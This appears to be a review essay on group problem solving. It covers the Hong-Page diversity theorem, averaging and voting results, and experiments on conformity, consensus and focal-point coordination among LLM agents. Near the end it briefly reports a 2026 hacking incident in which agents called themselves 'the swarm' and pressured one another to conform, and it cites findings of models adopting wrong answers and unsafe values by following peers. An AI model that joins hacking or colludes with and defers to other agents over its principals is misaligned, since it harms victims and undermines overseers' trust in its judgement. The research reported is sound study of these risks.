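3. A solver $\phi$ never makes a solution worse, and running it twice in a row gives the same result as running it once: $\phi(\phi(x)) = \phi(x)$.
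4. The problem is difficult: every solver fails to reach $x^*$ from at least one starting point.
5. The solvers are diverse: for every solution except $x^*$, at least one solver can move on from it.
6. One type of solver has a higher average than all the others.
7. All solvers face the same chances of starting at each point, and every point has some chance.
8. Solvers come from independent random draws in which every type has some chance, and the same type can come up any number of times.
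9. A group gets stuck only where all its members are stuck.

The theorem states that, with probability one, there are numbers $N_1 < N$ such that $N_1$ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the best $N_1$ from a separate draw of $N$.

The proof has two halves. Let $m$ now be the probability of drawing the rarest type. At any solution other than $x^*$, at least one type can move on, so a randomly drawn solver is stuck there with probability at most $1-m$. The chance that $n$ solvers are all stuck there is at most $(1-m)^n$. If $|X|$ is the number of solutions, the chance that the group has any common sticking point short of $x^*$ is at most

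$$(|X|-1)(1-m)^n$$

which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. A large random group therefore finds the best solution.

The other half is about the best solvers. In a large enough draw, the best type comes up more than $N_1$ times, so the top $N_1$ solvers are all copies of it. By assumption 3, these copies together do no better than a single copy, which by assumption 4 sometimes fails.

Thompson illustrates the proof with a die whose six faces represent six types of solver. Fifty rolls will include all six types 99.9% of the time, and ten thousand rolls will almost certainly include fifty copies of the best type. The theorem then compares a group containing every type with fifty copies of the best type.

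Hong and Page acknowledge that the identical copies are an artefact of having finitely many solutions. They write that the top solvers in a more general version are similar but not necessarily the same.

### Is the theorem trivial?

Thompson showed that the theorem is false without assumption 2. In her counterexample, two middling solutions have equal values, and some solvers move back and forth between them. This satisfies the diversity condition, but nobody makes progress, and the whole group does no better than its best member. The theorem is easy to repair, and Page had already done so in his 2007 book, *The Difference*.

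Her larger objection is that the repaired theorem hardly goes beyond its own assumptions. It assumes that all the types together always succeed and that the best type alone sometimes fails, so the full set must beat the best type. Romaniega makes the same point by proving a version without random draws, in which the claim about diversity takes only a few lines. The theorem with random draws needs probability theory only to get the right types into each group.

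The theorem also does not answer the hiring question. An organisation cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant, and if it could, they might divide the work between them, which the theorem's copies cannot do. As Thompson puts it, ten copies of an algorithm set to painting a house would "paint the same wall ten times over". Romaniega adds that the theorem in effect compares the single best applicant with a group large enough to contain whoever is needed to beat that applicant, rather than comparing the 20 best applicants with 20 chosen at random.

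Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that Thompson's criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that they showed a poor understanding of how social scientists use mathematics. He has a point about validity, since a short proof can be valid, and a model can be useful by showing exactly which conditions produce a result. But a proof can't establish whether those conditions hold in a company or a parliament, which is a factual question. Page went too far in his book when he said that diversity trumps ability is true in the way that $1+1=2$ is true.

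The theorem does not explain the simulation either, because the simulation breaks assumption 5. Thompson points to the second-highest point on the ring. A searcher can move on from it only if the highest point lies within the next 20 steps, and on a ring of 2,000 points the chance of that is about 1%. Otherwise, any searcher that reaches it gets stuck.

### Diversity or randomness?

Thompson also proposed that randomness, rather than diversity, explained the simulation's result. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm. She reasoned that if diversity were the cause, the most diverse groups should do best. She built groups with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Kuehn, otherwise a critic, thought her discussion of randomisation valuable.

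In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Singer (2019) defended the original interpretation and argued that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Hong and Page's measure compares two rules position by position. It therefore counts (10, 6, 17) and (17, 10, 6), which are both among Thompson's ten best, as completely different, although they try the same three steps.

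Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, instead built groups without using chance, so that each covered as many step lengths as possible. These groups clearly beat the random ones. This is a good answer to Thompson, because randomness can't explain the success of groups built without it. The result also fits the fact that a group's sticking points depend on which step lengths it has, not on their order.

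Outside the model, nobody has a list of agents' step lengths to show how their search methods differ. Varied answers are a poor substitute, because agents that word their plans differently may still overlook the same options.

### When expertise wins

Grim and colleagues first repeated the original simulation with groups of nine. The random groups averaged 94.82 and the best groups 92.53, and the random group won on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes. Grim and colleagues then found that the "best" rules had only been lucky, because the landscapes were random and the rules that did best on one had no advantage on the next. A real expert on fuel efficiency, by contrast, should do well with next year's cars as well as this year's.

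To make expertise possible, they smoothed the landscapes. They set random heights only at intervals and joined them with straight lines, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values. With a smoothing factor of 4, for example, the random heights were about four points apart. The same rules then did well on one landscape after another. Almost all of the best ones included a step of 1, which is useful for climbing a slope.

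When the smoothing factor rose above 4, the best groups overtook the random ones. Their lead was small (0.760 against 0.756 at a factor of 6, on a scale from 0 to 1) but consistent. It also depended on other settings:

- Longer steps helped the random groups. At a smoothing factor of 8, they regained the lead when the longest step was 24. As a rough rule, they won when the longest step was at least three times the smoothing factor.
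- Random groups also gained when the relay gave way to a tournament, in which all members search from the same point and the best result becomes everyone's next starting point.
- Small groups favoured the best performers, and large groups favoured random members.
- Groups that mixed the two often did better than either.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models can't reliably show whether or when it does.

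Romaniega also proved an opposite theorem, in which ability trumps diversity. In it, members can undo one another's changes, and the group gives up when this happens. A fully diverse group that loses only a little ability then does worse than a less diverse group whose members never make a solution worse. The theorem shows how far the Hong-Page conclusion depends on assumption 3, which rules out harmful members. Romaniega does not offer it as a description of society.

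Despite these objections, the Hong-Page results still support a claim about what is possible. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson gives the example of a track coach, who should obviously pick the fastest runners for a relay team. Hong and Page showed that this advice does not hold for every kind of team. This is because a new member in their model helps if it can make progress where the others are stuck. That takes some ability at those points, so the model does not support diversity without competence.

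### Averaging estimates

Another result that Page popularised, the diversity prediction theorem, is about groups that average their members' guesses. It holds for any set of numbers. Let the truth be $\theta$, the guesses $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and their average $\bar g$. Then

$$(\bar g-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2$$

The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. To prove this, we write each error as $g_i-\theta = (g_i-\bar g)+(\bar g-\theta)$, square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is $2(\bar g-\theta)$ times the average of $g_i-\bar g$, which is zero. The average squared error therefore equals the variance plus $(\bar g-\theta)^2$, and rearranging gives the theorem.

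Suppose the truth is 10 and three people guess 6, 12 and 15. Their average is 11, so the group's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, which average 15. The guesses differ from their own average by −5, 1 and 4, so the variance is $(25+1+16)/3 = 14$. The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance, or $1 = 15 - 14$.

More diversity can make a group less accurate, because changing a guess changes both terms in the formula. If the third person guesses 21 instead of 15, the variance rises from 14 to 38, but the average squared error rises from 15 to 47, so the group's error rises from 1 to 9. Romaniega notes that ability and diversity play unequal parts in the theorem. The group's error can never exceed the average individual error, so accurate members guarantee an accurate average, but diversity alone gives no such guarantee.

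The theorem also shows what happens when people influence one another's estimates. If the three people talk and all settle on 11, the variance falls from 14 to 0 and the average individual error falls from 15 to 1. The group's error is still 1, even though the group has lost all its diversity. Much the same happened in the Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues. Three people who were alike from the start and all guessed 6 would do worse, with a group error of 16 and no variance to subtract.

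### Voting

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic result on voting in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each member is right with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. If $p$ is more than one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If $p$ is less than one half, the majority becomes less accurate with size. With three voters, the majority is right with probability

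$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.7$, the majority of three independent voters is right with probability $0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$. If the three always vote alike, the probability is 0.7, the same as for one voter. If they copy a common vote half the time and vote independently otherwise, it is halfway between the two, at 0.742.

Correlation can also take the majority outside this range. Suppose that three voters answer ten questions and each gets exactly three of them wrong.

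| How the three voters' errors fall | Questions the majority gets right |
|---|---|
| No two voters are wrong on the same question | 10 |
| All three are wrong on the same questions | 7 |
| Exactly two are wrong together as often as possible | 6 |

In the last row, pairs of voters share mistakes on four questions, so the majority does worse than any single member. All the voters in the table are equally accurate, so the majority's results differ only because of where the voters' errors overlap. Testing each voter's accuracy would not reveal this overlap.

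### Copies of one model

Two AI agents with the same model and the same prompt are nearly copies in the Hong-Page theorem's sense. If the model always gave the same answer, the second agent would get stuck wherever the first did and add nothing.

Real agents choose their words partly at random, so another run may find something that the first one missed. Suppose each run has an independent probability $q$ of getting past a particular sticking point. Then at least one of $n$ runs gets past it with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is 0.1, 22 runs are enough for a 90% chance. If $q$ is 0.001, the same 22 runs give a 2% chance. Repeated runs therefore help when the model missed the answer by chance, but they are nearly useless when it lacks something it needs to find the answer.

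Finding a better answer also helps only if the group recognises it. The Hong-Page model assumes that all solvers can tell which of two solutions is better. Agents that write code can nearly do this when they have good tests to run, but agents that recommend a business strategy have no such tests, so they may pass over the best plan or replace it with a worse one.

Majority voting can raise accuracy less among copies of one model than among independent voters. When many copies vote on a question with two possible answers, the majority nearly always picks the answer the model favours. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 25% of the time on the rest. One copy is right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of three copies is right 74% of the time, and a vote of a thousand is right 75% of the time, because it almost always gets the last quarter of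 the questions wrong. A majority vote of a thousand independent voters, each with 70% accuracy on every question, would almost never be wrong. Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit, because adding copies brings the average closer to the model's typical answer, which may be far from the truth.

### The argument for diverse teams of AI agents

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, apply this tradition to AI. They argue that developers should stop aiming for one superintelligent model and build communities of different models, which they think are more likely to produce scientific breakthroughs.

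Singer and Garzino Demo expect three benefits from diversity. A diverse community explores more possible solutions. It is slower to settle on a wrong answer, as when a few dissenters kept alive the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers after most researchers had accepted that acid does. It can also let some members take risks while others are cautious, as when the Wright brothers pursued powered flight while most researchers considered it a long shot. Singer and Garzino Demo do not consider these advantages specific to humans. They add that AI agents avoid much of the drawback of diversity, since differences in training do not cause personal friction.

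The argument draws more from Hong and Page's results than they can support. Singer and Garzino Demo write that, on sufficiently difficult problems, diverse groups "can be expected to outperform expert groups". But Grim and colleagues, with Singer as a co-author, found that which group does better depends on the landscape, the available search rules and how the group works together. The historical cases were chosen with the outcome known, a weakness that critics also found in Janis's work. The dissenters on ulcers turned out to be right, but nobody has counted the dissenters who spent resources on ideas that failed. These communities also had a way to recognise a better answer, since experiments eventually showed who was right about ulcers and flight.

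Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to vary the agents: sampling at a higher temperature, giving them different perspectives through their prompts, and building them on different models. They expect using different models to create the deepest differences, especially if the models differ in training data and basic design. But Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, so they are only partly independent. Singer and Garzino Demo report no experiments, so whether mixing models helps enough to matter still needs to be tested on actual teams.

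The paper is also inconsistent about prompts. Singer and Garzino Demo doubt that one model can check itself by playing devil's advocate, because its "internal critics" will usually share its gaps. Yet they claim that agents running on the same model can bring the benefits of different search rules if they are prompted to reason as an economist and as a political theorist. Both claims can be partly true. A prompt may lead a model to use knowledge it would otherwise have ignored, which helps if ignoring that knowledge was why it got stuck. But if the model's training data left out a particular chemical reaction, which is their own example of a gap, both agents will lack that knowledge.

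## How AI agents that talk to each other come to agree

When AI agents work as a team, software pastes one agent's output into another's prompt. An agent working alone draws its answer $x$ from $P(x \mid C)$, the probabilities its model assigns to possible answers given the task $C$. An agent in a discussion draws from $P(x \mid C, H)$, where $H$ is the history of messages it has read. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes collaboration this way.

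Messages make copies of a model agree more often only if the model tends to go along with what it reads. Suppose two copies each choose A or B with equal probability when alone, so they agree half the time. If the second copy reads the first one's choice and repeats it 80% of the time, they agree 80% of the time. If it repeats the choice only 20% of the time, they agree less often than they would without communicating.

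AI agents that talk to each other usually come to agree. One influence is pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) lists others that earlier studies found, including the size of the majority, the model's uncertainty and training that rewards agreeable answers. Developers can also encourage agreement by prompting agents to build on one another's ideas. And if copies of one model read the same transcript with the same instructions, they draw their replies from the same distribution, which the conversation may have narrowed.

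### Following the majority

The simplest test of this pull is an experiment in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). It used ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Every agent started with one of two arbitrary options. One at a time, each agent saw the current choices of all the others and chose again. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, notes that the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. Most models still tended to pick the more popular option, and small leads could grow until the whole group agreed.

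One formula fits all the models. Let $m$ be the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B. An agent then picks A with probability

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(\beta m) + 1]$$

where $\beta$, the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the crowd. Suppose 60% of the agents choose A, so $m = 0.2$. If $\beta = 2$, the next agent picks A with probability 69%, which is more than A's current share, so the lead tends to grow. At a share of 69% the probability is already 82%, and the process levels off with about 98% of the group on one side. If $\beta = 0.5$, the next agent picks A with probability only 55%, and the lead tends to shrink. The dividing line is $\beta = 1$, because $\tanh(\beta m)$ is close to $\beta m$ when $m$ is small, so a small lead grows only if $\beta$ is greater than 1.

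De Marzo and colleagues found that the majority force weakens as the group grows, so each model has a critical size beyond which consensus becomes practically unattainable. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus at 1,000, the largest size tested. Among these models, all of them now old, the more capable ones could generally reach consensus in larger groups.

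*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduces the formula and proposes a reason for the limit. Agents recognised a three-to-one majority in a list of any length, but got worse at detecting a narrow majority as the list grew. On this account, large groups fail to agree because their members misread the list, rather than because they become more independent. Showing agents the totals might therefore remove the limit.

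The experimenters assigned the starting options, so the agents did not begin in agreement but reached it through what they read. Shared training still contributed by giving every copy the same tendency to follow the majority. The task had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether this tendency does harm, but *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that two follow-up preprints found models adopting wrong answers and unsafe values in the same way.

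### Shared conventions and hidden biases

Agents can also reach agreement when none of them sees the whole group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a naming game with 24 copies of a model. The software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 points if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters but did not mention that it belonged to a population.

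The four models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With three of them, the whole population was using one letter by about the fifteenth round; Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also converged, as did populations choosing among all 26 letters.

The game rewards matching, so this is successful coordination and doesn't suggest a poor decision. It also shows how much agreement interaction can create. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 2,000 times to choose one of ten letters with no history. Its choices were close to uniform, so two isolated copies would match only about 10% of the time.

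In their own version of the game, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert put 16 agents on fixed networks, with each agent linked to three neighbours, and ran it 432 times. Groups on centralised networks, which include tight local clusters, kept more competing letters in use than groups on decentralised ones. When agents had a longer memory, groups settled more slowly on decentralised networks and faster on centralised ones, where settling often meant that the group stayed divided.

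More surprisingly, Ashery and colleagues found that some letters won far more often than others, although each should win equally often if the letters were interchangeable. Sometimes this reflected an obvious preference among individual agents. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with A, and the population always settled on A. But populations also favoured certain letters when individual agents seemed to have no preference.

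The clearest case is a game with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. After one encounter, its choices were still balanced overall. After two, it chose M 56.3% of the time, and from then on M's lead was self-reinforcing because agents saw M more often in successful encounters.

The bias comes from how the model responds to particular histories. For example, an agent that had failed with one letter and then with the other went back to the first letter 85% of the time if that letter was M, but only 45% of the time if it was Q.

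Ashery and colleagues say that the effect appears to be specific to language models and that researchers should test it on people. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, goes too far when it calls the effect a phenomenon with "no human counterpart". It also goes too far when it suggests that the interaction itself can create collective order, because every copy of the model has the asymmetry between Q and M before the agents interact. This bias comes from shared training, but a test of first choices misses it because it appears only when an agent has a history to respond to, which interaction provides.

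Some conventions were also easier to overturn than others. Once a population had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. The share of these agents needed to make the rest of the population switch ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. A similar experiment on people had found a threshold of about 25%. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any such agents.

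### What changes as groups grow

The follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), supports the view that the bias is already in the model. The researchers gave single models every possible history of up to five encounters in a two-word game (1,365 in all, including the empty one) and recorded the probability of each word. They then simulated populations by looking up these probabilities instead of querying the model each time. The simulations closely matched runs with live agents. In this game, then, researchers can predict what a population will do by testing one isolated agent, provided they test how it responds to past encounters as well as what it chooses first.

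They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words, many chosen because models tend to show social bias on them. With 24 agents, interaction changed the models' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified some. Where agents started with a preference, the population could reach consensus on that word far more often than the preference alone would suggest.
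- It created others. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African" at the start, but their populations favoured "African".
- It reversed a few. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Individual agents preferred "her" and "his" almost equally, yet Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his".

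Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. In small ones, chance early in a run could decide the result. Across four increasingly large GPT-4o population sizes, the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100%. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama populations never reached consensus.

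At these rates, two groups that have no contact with each other would agree 53% of the time for the smallest GPT-4o populations, 96% for the third size and 100% for the largest. Messages within each group therefore made separate groups more alike. Two companies that each run a large team of agents on the same model could reach the same decision without communicating, even if single agents show no preference.

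In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, large groups failed to agree. Their agents read a list that got longer as the group grew, while Flint and colleagues' agents saw only their own last five encounters, regardless of group size. This probably explains the different results.

### Teams that write research proposals

Chen and colleagues studied a task closer to agents' actual work than naming games are. Small teams of agents discussed an AI research topic for several rounds and then wrote a proposal. For each way of organising a team, the researchers ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics. The main experiments used copies of one model, DeepSeek-V3, at a temperature of 0.7.

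They measured diversity with the Vendi score (roughly, the number of distinct proposals). When five doctoral students in AI compared sets of proposals, the score matched their judgement 87% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the proposals, also rated their quality from 1 to 10.

| Team | Diversity | Overall quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students, no leader | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
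| Senior leader with two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Mix of senior, mid-career and junior | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| Senior researchers without distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Interdisciplinary experts | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

The flat junior teams produced the most diverse proposals, and the interdisciplinary experts produced the least diverse. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to a combination of expertise and hierarchy. Senior researchers in a flat discussion produced slightly more diverse proposals than juniors did (3.02 against 2.89, scored within each topic), so seniority alone was not responsible.

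The transcripts also show deference. In about 61% of sessions with a leader, collaborators began by agreeing with or extending an earlier point, using phrases such as "Building on". Explicit disagreement appeared in fewer than 1%. The final proposals often recombined the themes the leader had assigned in the first round.

Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse arises "primarily from the interaction structure" rather than from a shortcoming of the models. Their design supports part of this conclusion, that the way a team is organised matters. With the same model, teams with a leader produced less diverse proposals within each topic than leaderless senior teams did at all three temperatures tested.

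But the design can't show that interaction reduced diversity, because that requires a comparison with isolated agents. Chen and colleagues generated proposals with single models and wrote a prompt for working alone, but they report no matched comparison between teams and the same agents working separately. Isolated agents might not reach even the 4.65 of the interdisciplinary teams.

Each team produced one proposal, so the scores measure how much separate teams differed from one another, not how much members disagreed within a team. Low diversity means that teams that never communicated with each other produced similar proposals. Groupthink within each team could cause this, but so could anything else the teams had in common.

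The similarity between interdisciplinary proposals may come from information shared in the prompts. Every interdisciplinary team consisted of an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher, whatever the topic. The most common words in these teams' titles included "multi-scale", "clinical" and "biological", as one would expect if every team tried to combine the same three fields. The prompts also told collaborators under a leader to follow the leader's assignments, so their deference may be obedience to the prompt.

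The group-size result shows that extra agents added little diversity, but not that they reduced it. Total diversity within each topic rose slightly, from 3.09 in teams of three to 3.32 in teams of seven. Diversity divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47, but only because the total was divided by seven instead of three. If the total had stayed at 3.09, the ratio would have fallen to 0.44. Each score covered 50 proposals regardless of team size, so there was no reason for it to grow in proportion to the team.

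Some further tests fit the conclusion poorly. If reading one another's messages were the main problem, agents that wrote their first contributions without seeing the others' should have produced more diverse proposals. Among senior researchers, diversity within topics was 2.67 with this blind start and 3.13 when team members saw the full conversation throughout. The blind start made almost no difference among juniors. In tests with GPT-5.1, it gave a diversity of 2.53, higher than the standard discussion (1.66) but lower than full visibility (2.82). Chen and colleagues base their claim that blind writing raises diversity on the early rounds of discussion, not on the finished proposals.

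Replacing the three copies of DeepSeek-V3 with three different models raised diversity within topics from 2.75 to 3.40 for junior teams, across all 20 topics. For interdisciplinary teams it rose from 2.20 to 2.94, but the mixed-model teams covered only five of the topics. Chen and colleagues think that different models break up a polite consensus. But diversity would also rise if shared training had caused part of the similarity, and they suggest that GPT-5.1's training limits its diversity regardless of structure.

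One of their baselines is also unclear. Teams of senior researchers without distinct roles score 3.09 within topics in the temperature tests, but the comparison with mixed-model teams implies a score of 1.66. These teams would be more diverse than the junior ones at 3.09 but much less diverse at 1.66.

### Wrong answers from insiders and outsiders

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Soffer and colleagues first recorded each model's answer alone. They then showed the model the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. They measured conformity as the share of trials in which the model switched from its own answer to the peers' wrong one. They tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's line test, science questions and logic puzzles.

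Models conformed to unlabelled peers 13.3% of the time. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, conformed in 40.8% of trials, while the other eleven averaged about 11%. The overall rate is well below the 32% that Dominic Abrams and colleagues found for people in a similar 1990 experiment, though the tasks differed.

Soffer and colleagues then told the models which group they and their peers belonged to. The groups were AI or human, the same or a different model family, or simply "Blue" and "Green".

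| Who gives the wrong answer | Models answering directly | Models reasoning first | People (Abrams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled peers | 13.3% | 6.7% | 32% |
| Own group | 16.7% | 8.1% | 58% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.6% | 8% |

The labels affected conformity in the same direction as in people, but much less. Among outsider labels, meaningless colours reduced conformity the most, to 4.2%. The exception was human majorities, which models conformed to about as much as to unlabelled peers. Soffer and colleagues suggest this may be because models are trained to defer to people, or because they assume unlabelled participants are human.

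Asking models to reason before answering halved conformity to unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of group labels. This is encouraging, since many current agents reason by default. But resisting influence can also mean rejecting good advice. Soffer and colleagues cite research in which reasoning made models less likely to accept the majority's answer when it was correct.

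People and models differed most in their response to an ally. In Asch's experiments, one person who gave the right answer greatly reduced conformity. Among the models answering directly, a correct ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority was from the model's own group and the ally was from the other group, the ally raised conformity to 21.4%. Soffer and colleagues mention two other studies with conflicting results: a few correct answers reduced conformity on visual tasks, while a single ally increased it in most models on multiple-choice questions.

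### Which human processes have a counterpart

An agent that adopts a wrong answer has conformed, but groupthink concerns how a group makes decisions. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *GILCID* that earlier work had documented conformity in individual models without establishing whether interaction produces group-level phenomena. Their framework for measuring groupthink in groups of agents draws on the classical theory and on experiments with human groups. A full test of Janis's model would have to go beyond measuring agreement and vary the conditions he proposed, such as cohesion and directive leadership, to see whether decisions got worse.

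Informational influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, has a fairly clear counterpart among AI agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that agents' choices in the naming game fitted a rule called fictitious play, in which a player predicts a partner's next move from the partner's past moves and responds to that prediction. Soffer and colleagues found that models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when its members were labelled "safety-aligned", and 6.2% when they were labelled as not safety-aligned. Giving more weight to a credible source can be sensible, although safety training is little evidence of skill at logic puzzles.

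Evidence cannot fully explain why the agents agree. Agents in both experiments responded to the group, even though a colour label doesn't indicate whether a peer is right and De Marzo and colleagues' task had no right answer to learn. The simplest explanation is that the model continues a pattern in its prompt, which requires neither judging the evidence nor wanting approval.

These findings only partly resemble information cascades. Like people in a cascade, De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw choices without the reasons behind them, but they had no private signals to ignore. Hidden-profile tasks are closer to a cascade because each agent starts with facts that the others lack. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that teams of agents fail on these tasks too.

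There is also evidence that agents respond to authority, including Soffer and colleagues' results on credentials. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* that appeals to credibility or logic could sway an agent's judgement, depending on the context. Chen and colleagues' results on leaders are weaker evidence, because the collaborators were prompted to follow the leaders.

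Fear of exclusion is much harder to establish. Soffer and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Mikako Bito and others that claims normative conformity in language models. Researchers could adapt Deutsch and Gerard's test with anonymous answers by varying whether the prompt says that others will see the agent's answer. If agents conformed more when told that others would see their answers, that might show only that the model reproduces how people write in such situations. De Marzo and colleagues' agents followed the majority even though they had no memory and nothing to lose, so fear isn't needed to explain that result.

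The evidence on cohesion is also thin. The closest these experiments come to it is group labels, which researchers have used to create cohesion among people. The labels raised conformity by about three percentage points, but agents could respond to a label without being attached to the group. Soffer and colleagues also point to a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. According to their account of the investigation, the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and put strong pressure on one another to conform. That looks more like Janis's cohesive group than anything in the laboratory studies, but without a comparison group, it is unclear whether the shared identity caused the conformity.

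Production blocking, the loss of ideas while people wait to speak, probably doesn't happen among AI agents. An agent does nothing between turns, so it forms no ideas that it could forget while waiting, and developers can avoid the wait by running agents in parallel.

Influence on agents is also easier to reverse than influence on people, who cannot go back to what they thought before a meeting once they have changed their minds. An experimenter can delete the other agents' messages from an agent's prompt and ask again, and the new answer comes from the same distribution as before the discussion.

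## AI agents that choose alike without any contact

Isolated agents cannot influence one another, but an agent that knows another is answering the same question can try to predict the other's answer and then match or avoid it. Experiments on isolated agents can therefore measure how similar their answers are when they have no incentive to match or differ, and how well they coordinate their answers when given such an incentive.

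### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people coordinate without communicating. Suppose two people win a prize only if they make the same call, heads or tails. Neither has a logical reason to prefer one side, but most people choose heads and win. An option that stands out in this way is a focal point, or Schelling point. The Eiffel Tower is a focal point for two people who have to meet in Paris but have not agreed where.

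Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, studied such games experimentally. They distinguished three ways an option can attract people. It may be the first to come to mind (primary salience). A player may expect it to be the first to come to the partner's mind (secondary salience). Or it may be the obvious answer for anyone trying to match, even if few people would otherwise think of it (Schelling salience). They found that people match more often when they try to than when they don't, which primary salience alone would not explain.

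### The naming experiment

Ballestero and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on people and AI agents in November 2025. Its 12 open questions asked for any athlete, car manufacturer, city, colour, disease, flower, food, shape, letter, month, positive number or character trait. In the picking treatment, any valid answer would do. In the coordination treatment, players earned a reward only if they matched a partner's answer. In the divergence treatment, they earned one only if their answer was different from their partner's.

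The researchers recruited the 301 Americans online and assigned each to one treatment, with a possible bonus of a dollar. They also put each question to 16 models 50 times per treatment, which produced 28,800 answers. The models had other AI agents as partners, and their reward existed only in the prompt.

| Agreement rate | People | Copies of one model | Pairs across the 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
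| Picking | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Coordination | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Divergence | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of one model agreed with each other about four times as often as people did when they had nothing to gain from matching. Ballestero and colleagues call this baseline similarity "primary monoculture". They use "strategic monoculture" for similarity that agents raise or lower because they are rewarded for matching or differing. Both people and models adjusted in this way, but the models were much better than people at matching and worse at differing.

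Players win the divergence game by making different choices. Models do worse at it than people, mostly when a model is paired with a copy of itself. People won 96% of the time, pairs of different models from the set of 16 won 92%, and copies of the same model won 73%.

Agreement also varied widely between models. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed at least 92% of the time in every treatment, apparently regardless of the reward. Without Gemma, the average for copies in the divergence treatment falls from 27% to about 23%. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates of 11% and 12% in that treatment, still well above the rate for people. When the researchers asked 50 people to differ, the participants gave about 30 distinct answers per question, compared with about seven from 50 runs of GPT-4o.

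Some of the answers suggest strategic reasoning. When models could pick any positive number, they mostly chose 7 or 42, and only 6% chose 1. When they had to match, 79% chose 1, which is an obvious number to coordinate on. People did something similar with months. Only 11% picked November freely, but 36% chose it when they had to match, presumably because the experiment took place in November. The models chose January instead.

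Small changes in wording can move the focal point. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal test, gave 75 prompts to five models from different companies. The models knew that they scored a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. All five answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10. Across all the prompts, they averaged about 1.7 matches out of a possible four, or 43%. They did well on concrete prompts such as "A capital in Europe" and worse on vague ones. The test didn't include a condition in which the models answered without trying to match, so it can't show whether they agreed through strategy or shared habit.

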